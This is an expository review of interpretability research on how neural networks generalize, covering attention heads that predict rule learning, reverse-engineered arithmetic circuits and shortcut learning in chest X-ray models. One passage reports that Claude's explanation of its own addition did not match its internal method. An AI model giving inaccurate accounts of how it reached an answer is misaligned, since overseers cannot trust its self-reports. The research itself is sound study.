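When one of these models reaches the end of a string, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the string's positions. Li and colleagues checked whether these weights separated the *violations*, the positions where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. In "())(" only the third position is a violation. A head could separate it from the others by giving it a weight of 0.7 and each of them 0.1, or by giving it 0.04 and each of them 0.32.

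Familiar strings can also contain violations, but a model that counts can reject those strings without locating the violations, so a head that does locate them is a clue that the model is sensitive to nesting. Li and colleagues looked for heads that separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because 32% of the models that rejected most unfamiliar strings had none.

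Li and colleagues also tested predictions on models they had not used to fit the predictor. They measured success by the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared the heads with two other predictors. One was a statistical model that used five general measures of attention, such as the largest weight, without reference to violations. The other used only a model's number of layers, number of heads and weight decay.

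| Basis for the prediction | New models, random split | New models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that separate violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five measures of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who had already trained many similar models would best predict the learned rule from the training settings alone. The internal signs are useful when nobody has tried a given combination of settings. Some of their apparent success in the random split probably also came from model depth, since one-layer models never had these heads and never learned to nest.

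The five general measures predicted the rule at least as well as the heads that Li and colleagues had interpreted. So predicting the rule did not require understanding what a head responds to, although that understanding gave the researchers a reason to expect the prediction to work.

### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

A natural explanation is that the model rejects a string because its heads find violations. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation that made every head spread its attention evenly over the positions available to it. A transformer can in principle still check nesting with even attention, but the heads in these models could no longer pick out violations.

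The effect of ablation depended on how the heads behaved on unfamiliar strings. Some heads always gave more weight to violations, and ablation made models with these heads reject fewer unfamiliar strings, as expected under the natural explanation. Others, called *sign-matching* heads, gave more weight to violations only if the string as a whole had too many closing parentheses, and otherwise gave more weight to the remaining positions. Models with sign-matching heads tended to follow the nesting rule, but ablation made them reject *more* unfamiliar strings, so the heads were suppressing the same rule that their presence predicted. Ablating one head at a time had the same effects, but weaker.

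This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as a real prediction would require, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. This difference may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment therefore shows that a head can predict a rule while working against it, but it doesn't show that most of the heads used for prediction do so.

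Ablation also affected familiar and unfamiliar strings very differently. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds correlated at just 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but fail on others. Whatever the cause, an ablation's small effect on familiar data is weak evidence that the disabled part will be unimportant on other data.

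### A second test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that turned English statements into questions. The training data fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary there. The rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

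The models all had the same design and got every held-out sentence of the familiar kind right, but they differed on sentences like this one. Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that gave a weight of more than 0.2 to the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences, and found one in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply rates of about 40% among the 20 models without such a head and about two thirds among all 79. The presence of the head therefore helps predict which rule a model has learned, but only modestly, and less well than in the parenthesis models.

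Ablating these heads changed behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads did not noticeably support or suppress the main-clause rule. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the parenthesis models as "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

### Predicting individual answers in a language model

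Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, judged causal methods more favourably, but they tried to predict whether a model's answer to a particular question would be right, rather than which rule the model would follow. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights.

One task was to say whether an item's price lies between two others. Earlier research had proposed an algorithm that compares the item's price with the lower price and with the upper one. Huang and colleagues first used familiar questions to find where the model stores the results of these two comparisons. To test an unfamiliar question, they copied one of the results stored for that question into the model while it was answering a familiar one. If the model then gave the answer the algorithm implies,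 it had probably made that comparison properly for the unfamiliar question. They repeated this with several familiar questions and called the method *counterfactual simulation*.

The researchers compared counterfactual simulation with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise right answers from the model's internal activity at the end of the question. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and simulation 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency format, for instance from dollar signs to lira signs, the probe fell to 0.627 and simulation only to 0.856. The probe seems to have had the same weakness as the models it was meant to check, because it relied on signs of success that were no longer reliable in the new format.

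Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of ten cases, spanning five tasks with two changes each, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. With a cruder way of scoring the simulated answers, however, it scored only 0.624 on the changed currency. On familiar questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, simulation did no better than the model's own confidence, probably because researchers know little about how models answer such varied questions.

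A strong causal effect on the answer did not guarantee that a feature would predict correctness. Some activity in early layers had such an effect but predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes it easily even when it goes on to answer incorrectly.

The two studies are compatible. Huang and colleagues examined the model while it processed the unfamiliar input, so their method could warn users about a doubtful answer. Li and colleagues used only familiar inputs, so their method could in principle help a developer choose between models before release.

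Later research on image classifiers also predicts behaviour without identifying a mechanism. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) measured the shape of the region that a model's internal activity occupies for each category of object. Models whose regions had fewer effective dimensions on pictures like their training data tended to do worse on pictures that differed from it. Such measures also predicted more reliably than ordinary accuracy how well existing models would transfer to new data.

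### Whether a good predictor must describe the mechanism

Researchers call an account of a model *faithful* if it correctly describes what causes the model's outputs. Li and colleagues argue that an account can be useful without being faithful, as long as it predicts what the model will do. They compare such an account to the finding that people with red hair respond differently to some painkillers, which an anaesthetist can use without believing that hair colour affects pain. Their position resembles that of van Fraassen, who values successful prediction in scientific theories over truth about what nobody can observe.

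The opposing view is that correlations are too fragile to trust when conditions change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a link between internal activity and some property may come from a third factor that affects both. Depth and weight decay could be such factors in the parenthesis models. Li and colleagues partly addressed this worry by predicting the behaviour of models with unseen settings. The predictions were worse but still better than chance.

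In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) state precisely what a faithful account requires. Each step of a proposed algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must have the same effect as changing the step. An account of nesting based on sign-matching heads fails this standard because disabling the heads strengthens nesting.

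But a causal explanation based only on familiar data can be underspecified in the same way as the model it explains. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine Spanish words could be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and experiments on similar sentences could not distinguish the two. The model would be inferring gender from a person's job only if the neuron were responding to "doctor".

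Something similar happens in real models. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a model actively uses different directions in its internal activity when the data shift, so explanations fitted to familiar data match the model less well. They address this by realigning the explanation using unlabelled examples of the shifted data, which a developer may not have in advance.

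How much faithfulness matters depends on the goal. A developer choosing among parenthesis models could pick one with a violation-separating head and would usually get one that nests. But a developer who amplified a model's sign-matching heads to make it nest more might well make it nest less, because a feature that predicts a behaviour doesn't necessarily cause it.

Predictions made without a mechanism are also hard to trust for shifts that nobody can test yet, which is where they would be most valuable. Li and colleagues could confirm that their heads predicted nesting because they had the unfamiliar strings and could run every model on them. Anyone who can do that can test a new model directly and doesn't need the heads. For a shift that can't be tested yet, a developer has to trust that the correlation still holds. A faithful account of the mechanism gives at least some reason to expect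 it to hold, or shows what would break it. Biderman and colleagues similarly treat successful prediction as a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding in the science of training.

### Larger models

It is uncertain how far these methods carry over to large models. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of models on tasks with two known rules. Few developers could afford to train that many large models from scratch, and nobody can list all the rules a large model might have learned. Li and colleagues also expect single attention heads to matter less in larger models, which would make a sign like theirs harder to find.

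Developers can save compute by fine-tuning one large model many times, as in the BERT comparison, instead of training many models from scratch, but this misses some of the variation. In the experiments on gender and jobs, the results also differed systematically between the five versions of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues had trained from scratch.

Differences caused by random seeds may shrink as models get larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how similar next-word predictions were across language models trained with different seeds. The predictions diverged for a period, then became more similar again late in training for larger models, but never did for the smallest. They were less similar for rare words than for common ones, and models that had learned different rules would be most likely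 to differ on unusual inputs. Greater similarity also wouldn't show that the models had learned a reliable rule, because they could all have learned the same shortcut.

A competition is now testing prediction on more capable models, with a task based on mathematical olympiad problems (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). Given a problem that a model has solved, entrants must predict from the model's behaviour and internal activity whether it will also solve most of a set of altered versions. For many problems, the organizers wrote a short program that computes the answer from the numbers in the question. In one geometry problem, for example, they can generate as many new versions as they need by changing the triangle's side lengths.

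The organizers leave out cases where the model doesn't clearly succeed or fail, which should make prediction easier. Even so, their first attempts did only moderately well on a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. A probe of the model's internal activity was right up to 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a method based on the model's uncertainty while it wrote its solution reached 69.2%. These are the best results from several types of classifier on a small sample, with margins of ±7.5 and ±10.1 points, so the probe may be little better than guessing. The uncertainty-based method doesn't identify any rule the model is using. The organizers scheduled the final results, including those for larger models, for December 2026.

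## Reverse-engineered arithmetic in small networks and language models

Arithmetic is one of the few tasks for which researchers have recovered a trained network's method in enough detail to write it down as a formula. It suits this work because the right answers are undisputed and there are several known ways to reach them. A network could get the same score on an addition test by memorizing sums, following a general procedure, or combining many partial rules.

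### A network that adds by rotating

In *modular addition*, totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping back to 0 at 113. There are 12,769 possible addition problems, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump *grokking*.

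By then the network was adding by rotation. On a ten-hour clock, numbered 0 to 9, each hour is a turn of 36 degrees. Adding 7 and 8 moves the hand seven hours from 0 and then eight more. That is 540 degrees, or a full circle plus 180 degrees, so the hand points to 5. This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs missing from the training data.

The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle. It adds two angles using the trigonometric rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total, and outputs the answer with the highest score. In the example, 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, and 0, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

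On a 113-hour clock the neighbours would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1, so the network uses several clocks that turn by different amounts. Suppose we add a second clock to the ten-hour example, on which each hour is a turn of 108 degrees. The number 5 also scores 1 on this clock, but 4 and 6 score −0.31. When the two clocks' scores are added, 5 gets a total of 2 and no other number gets more than 0.5. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five clocks.

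They tested this account by altering the network. Replacing 433 of the 512 *neurons* (single units) in its middle layer with simple formulas derived from the account did not change its accuracy. Removing any of the five clocks from the output raised the error significantly, but removing everything else cut the error by 70%. If the account had missed something the network needed, that last change should have raised the error.

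Knowing the final method also let them look for it earlier in training. At each stage they removed the five clocks from the output and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. For the first 1,400 passes the network did not use the clocks, because it was memorizing. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them did increasing damage, so the network was relying more on rotation even for sums it had already memorized. Test accuracy stayed low throughout this period and jumped only when weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers.

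In the earlier example with shape and background, weight decay kept the model relying on the background because using shape required a large weight. Here weight decay favours the general method, which takes less weight than memorizing several thousand sums. These networks never went from memorizing to generalizing without weight decay or another form of regularization, and they generalized without a delay when trained on enough sums. *Grokking* therefore depends on the details of training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of how the clocks emerge from random starting weights.

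A network can be forming a general method while its test score is still low, and it can also reach a high score by using a shortcut. Nobody needs to understand this network's mechanism to trust it once training is finished, because a computer can quickly check all 12,769 sums. The result is more important as proof that gradient descent can find a general method even when memorizing would be enough for a perfect training score.

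### The clock and the pizza

Networks can solve modular addition in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The version with ordinary attention used the clock method, while the version that gave every position equal attention used what they called the *pizza* method.

Both versions place the numbers on a circle, but the pizza method takes the midpoint of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a ten-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 5. They sit at 252 and 288 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 270 degrees. The midpoint of 2 and 3, which also add up to 5, lies in the opposite direction, at 90 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 5 has its midpoint on that same line through the centre, and each other total has its own line. To find the answer, the network only has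 to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 10-hour clock, the pairs 0 and 5 and 1 and 6 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 5 and the second to 7. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The network uses several circles with different spacings, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

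Networks trained on the same sums can learn different methods, depending on their architecture. The clock method requires multiplication, which attention makes easier, while the pizza method needs only something like an absolute value. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, they found sharp switches between the two methods. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel.

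*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the varied circuits all carry out the same algorithm when described abstractly enough. That may be right, but the abstract description leaves out which pairs of numbers are hard for a particular network, and someone assessing its reliability would want to know that.

### A shortcut that a large test missed

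Reverse-engineering has also exposed a shortcut in a network with a perfect test score. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that work on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Each link has a length, and the first task was to find the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, the standard solution, repeatedly updates an estimate of each point's shortest distance from a starting point. Suppose a point has two neighbours, one at distance 3 from the start and connected to the point by a link of length 4, the other at distance 5 and connected by a link of length 1. The routes through them have lengths 7 and 6, so the new estimate is 6. He and colleagues trained a network on a few graphs of up to six points, and it did well on hundreds of random graphs of up to 200 points. Their method for finding circuits picked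 out 10 of the network's 18,240 connections. Those ten alone worked as well as the whole network, and without them the network failed completely.

He and colleagues then trained another network to do a second task as well, which was to say whether a point could be reached from the start at all. The textbook method for this spreads outwards from the start and marks each point it reaches, ignoring the lengths of the links. The network got every reachability question in the test right, but its circuit was almost identical to the one for distances. Its reachability score for each point was

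−0.2927 × (the network's internal value for the distance) + 2.6463

This is positive only when the internal value is below about 9. The network calculated each point's distance and classified it as reachable if it was near enough.

The formula implies that the network would give the wrong answer for a point that can be reached only along very long links. The test graphs evidently contained few or no such points, and He and colleagues stress that even a large out-of-distribution test had not revealed the shortcut. The rule is always right on graphs where no route is long enough to cross the cutoff, so the flaw matters only if someone uses the network on graphs with longer routes. A user can identify those graphs from the formula, but not from the perfect test score.

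### How language models subtract 68 from 226

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so there was little reason to expect them to use a method as tidy as rotation. Nikankin and colleagues, whose "bag of heuristics" came up earlier, studied four of these models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models bare questions such as "226 − 68 =" and examined how each produced its answer in a single step, without writing anything else first.

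They used *activation patching* to find the components that mattered. They first ran the model on a different question, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded every component's activity. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with the recorded version. If this made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component was helping to determine the answer.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the end of the question. From the middle of the network onwards, layers of neurons at that position produced the answer. To check this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of every other component with its average over many questions. They then measured *faithfulness*, which is 1 if the circuit supports the right answer as strongly as the full model does and 0 if it does no better than a model in which every component is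 averaged. The circuits for the four operations scored 0.96 on average. Multiplication scored lowest, at 0.90, even though its circuit included 20 attention heads and the others included only six each.

Only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were necessary, roughly 1.5% of the total. Over 16 layers that makes 3,200 neurons for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each neuron was active and found several recurring patterns:

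- the answer, or one of the two numbers, falls in a certain range
- it leaves a certain remainder, for example when divided by 8
- it has certain digits in certain places
- the two numbers are equal, in which case a subtraction neuron favours the answer 0

A program then compared every neuron with a long list of such patterns. It counted a match if at least 60% of the questions that fitted the pattern were among those to which the neuron responded or contributed most. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one heuristic. The threshold is fairly loose, since a neuron labelled "answers from 150 to 180" might miss up to 40% of the questions with answers in that range. The researchers also chose the patterns themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that people may see only patterns that seem natural to them.

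Two ablation experiments tested whether the heuristics produced the answers. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On questions that fitted the heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other questions. In the second, they disabled neurons from the heuristics that should apply to a particular question. The model then failed far more often than when they disabled the same number of neurons from other heuristics. The second result is stronger evidence because the experimenters had to predict from the numbers in the question which neurons the model would need.

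The models were not equally good at arithmetic. With both numbers between 0 and 300, their accuracy was as follows.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores overstate how well the two weaker models divide. Correct answers were rounded down to whole numbers, which made half of them 0, so a model that always answered 0 would have scored 50%.

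Nikankin and colleagues also investigated why Llama3-8B sometimes failed, comparing 50 questions it got right with 50 it got wrong. Slightly more neurons applied to the questions it got wrong, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers had expected too few heuristics to apply to those questions. Both the difference and the sample were small, but the result suggests that the model had relevant rules for the questions it failed and that these rules gave the right answer too little support.

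Finally, they traced the heuristics through the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose developers had published saved copies from many stages. The heuristics built up gradually, and in every copy examined, those found in the finished model already accounted for most of its accuracy. Disabling the 25 most relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at each stage. They found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced, or of a late switch like the one in modular addition. But Pythia-6.9B never became good at these sums, so a model that did may develop differently.

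### Do language models add with clocks?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied nearly the same models and reached a different conclusion. They argued that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all use a version of the clock method to add two numbers below 100.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that the models it studied represent a number as a position on several circles and one straight line, a shape called a *generalized helix*. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and the line tracks the number's overall size. For 36 + 59, the two numbers sit at 216 and 324 degrees on the circle that repeats every 10. These add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, which corresponds to a last digit of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, they sit at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees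 and correspond to 95. The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which has the same position on that circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested this with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then swapped in activity stored from a run with the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Swapping in only the part described by the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses to add. It did worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

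In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the end of the question, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The account is weakest on the middle step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the model combines the two helices using trigonometric rules, as the small networks do, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. They also found that the helix for the total mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, and they accept that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

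*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports another mixture of methods in Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that works out the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it did the sum. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but its way of adding developed during training without them.

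These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to one point on the circle repeating every 10 will look like a heuristic for answers ending in a particular digit, such as 8, and one that responds to the line and the largest circle will look like a heuristic for a range of answers. Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found could therefore be the last stage of a clock method, the part that turns a position into a number. But Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism, and their study covers all four operations, not just addition.

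The two studies also tested the models under different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and added instructions to the questions. GPT-J got 80.5% of their sums right, compared with 23% in the other study. A model may well use a neater method for easy sums than for hard ones.

The disagreement is about how a model adds two numbers. A model that adds by rotation uses the same calculation for every pair, whereas one that uses separate rules for separate cases may have no rule for some pairs.

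### What studies from 2026 add

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a Llama model with about a billion weights after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The last digit of each number was easy to read from the model's internal activity, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent, which is hard to reconcile with a clock mechanism. An intervention improved the representations, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. So a model can have good representations of numbers without having a general procedure for adding them. The paper also notes that longer numbers test both the representation and the procedure, so a failure could come from either.

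The "Kripkean challenge" in its title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. What makes it true that the person was adding, rather than following a rule that matches addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise? The person's past answers fit both rules, so they can't settle the question. With a network, researchers can at least look for the rule inside.

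The earlier studies mostly used sums written in symbols. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether models use the same neurons when the sum appears in a word problem or in computer code. It cites previous research in which a circuit that handled simple arithmetic prompts failed on both, apparently because these more complex formats needed extra components. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 on one format may therefore explain much less of the model's behavior on another.

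More capable models may also change method with the length of the numbers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. The formula fitted the addition errors of Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. It fitted all three when the prompt made them follow one fixed procedure of splitting the numbers into digits and writing down every step. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro normally uses different algorithms for different lengths. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the pattern of errors, not from inside the model.

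If that explanation is right, no single circuit would describe how such a model adds. Findings from GPT-J and Llama3-8B, which had to answer in one step, also may not apply to current models, which can write out intermediate results or run a program. A model might use rules that work only for some sums when it answers in one step, but follow a sound procedure when it writes out the steps.

### Can a bag of heuristics be reliable?

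Nikankin and colleagues contrast the heuristics they found with a robust algorithm. But partial rules can combine to give an exact answer, as in the earlier example of 226 − 68, and some sets of rules do so for every question in a range.

Rules about remainders, one of the types they found, give a clear example. Dividing 226 by 7, 11 and 13 leaves remainders of 2, 6 and 5, and dividing 68 leaves 5, 2 and 3. Subtracting the second set from the first, and adding the divisor whenever the result is negative, gives 4, 4 and 2, which are the remainders of 226 − 68. Each remainder alone fits dozens of numbers from 0 to 1,000, but only 158 has all three. Because 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, no two numbers in that range share all three remainders, so these rules solve every subtraction whose answer lies within it. They fail for larger answers, since 1,159 leaves the same remainders as 158.

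The two paths in Claude could fit together in a similar way. If the rough estimate is never off by more than 4, the nearest number with the right last digit is always the right answer. But if the estimate for 36 + 59 were 101, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, and the correct sum is 95. A model that adds this way should therefore make errors of exactly ten, which an experimenter could look for.

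A set of heuristics is reliable if something guarantees that together they cover every case. Each logic gate in a pocket calculator follows a trivial rule about two signals, but nobody calls the calculator a bag of heuristics, because its designers arranged the gates so that every sum comes out right. Gradient descent does not guarantee that the heuristics a model learns will cover every case.

The neurons in Llama3-8B also match their rules only loosely, and the model combines them by adding up many small contributions, so a wrong answer can score slightly higher than the right one. Its 84% accuracy on multiplication is well below what a reliable mechanism would achieve. But as with the Tower of Hanoi, mistakes alone don't show that a model lacks an algorithm, since a clock method with noisy angles would also make errors.

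A model that relies on heuristics might still have been able to learn something better. The four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied receive a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it difficult to work digit by digit as people do. They say that models that receive each digit separately might use different methods.

Column addition repeats the same step for each digit, so it works for numbers of any length, whereas the remainder rules above fail for answers over 1,000.

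### When several explanations fit

All of this assumes that researchers can tell which method a network is using. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) doubted that the usual tests can do so. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute *exclusive or*, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough for a computer to search every possible circuit.

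They found 85 different circuits that each gave perfect answers on their own. An average circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways, all consistent with the neurons' activity. They also started from two recipes for the task and tried to match them to the neurons. One recipe checks that at least one input is 1, but not both. The other checks for "first but not second" or "second but not first". Both recipes passed a strict causal test of the kind described earlier, which compares changes to the network with changes to the recipe. In total, they found 159 ways of matching one recipe or the other to the neurons.

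The problem got worse in slightly larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. These explanations were not *identifiable*, the term statisticians use for a quantity whose value can be determined from the data.

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful, much as Li and colleagues argued about faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and they point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

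This reply mostly answers the concern about reliability. The two methods of computing exclusive-or give the same output on all four possible inputs, so it doesn't matter to a user which one the network follows. Rival explanations are a problem when they agree on every input tried so far but disagree on others, as the counting and nesting rules for parentheses did.

Another reply, suggested by Méloux and colleagues, is to require an explanation to account for the whole network's activity and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest candidate would be enough. Many of the 85 circuits were probably just overlapping parts of a network with spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, up to about four tasks, the number of explanations also fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

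The dispute over the clock and pizza methods shows that finer measurements can separate rival explanations. In the network without ordinary attention, the pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs from a single circle. The clock formula accounted for about 75%, which might have seemed a reasonable fit without the comparison. The comparison was possible only because Zhong and colleagues had thought of the pizza method.

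It is unclear how far the problem extends to large models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size should explain why. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid part of the difficulty by testing whether two models use the same method without identifying that method. They make many variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the internal activity of one model's variants is about as similar to the other model's activity as to the original's, they conclude that the two models share a method.

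To test this, they built transformers by hand that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six designs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Models with the same design got high similarity scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, although every model was at least 96% accurate.

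The test was then applied to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Comparisons between models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. These results agree with earlier studies that traced the circuits by hand. On this task, a Pythia model with 160 million weights appeared to use the same method as one with 2.8 billion.

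Researchers could use a test like this to check, rather than assume, that a finding about a small model carries over to a large one. A high score doesn't show that the shared method is reliable, because two models that rely on the same shortcut would also score highly.

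## What failures in deployed systems have revealed

Nobody has reverse-engineered most of the models that hospitals and software companies use. People usually discover a shortcut in such a model when it performs worse in use than it did in testing, and then have to work back to the cause. *External validation* (testing a finished model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data) can reveal the problem earlier.

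### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

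The network did worse when tested on each hospital separately, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, which was the first clue to the cause. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of those from the NIH. If we pair every X-ray showing pneumonia with every X-ray without it, about 73% of the pairs have the pneumonia X-ray from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray gets all of these pairs right. It also gets half of the same-hospital pairs right by chance, which brings its AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

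A network trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify it as coming from the NIH.

To test whether pneumonia detectors used this information, the researchers built training sets with equal numbers of patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

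| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network scored higher on its own test set when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, but its scores on the Indiana X-rays did not improve. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise, and the apparent decline in the last column may be partly due to chance.

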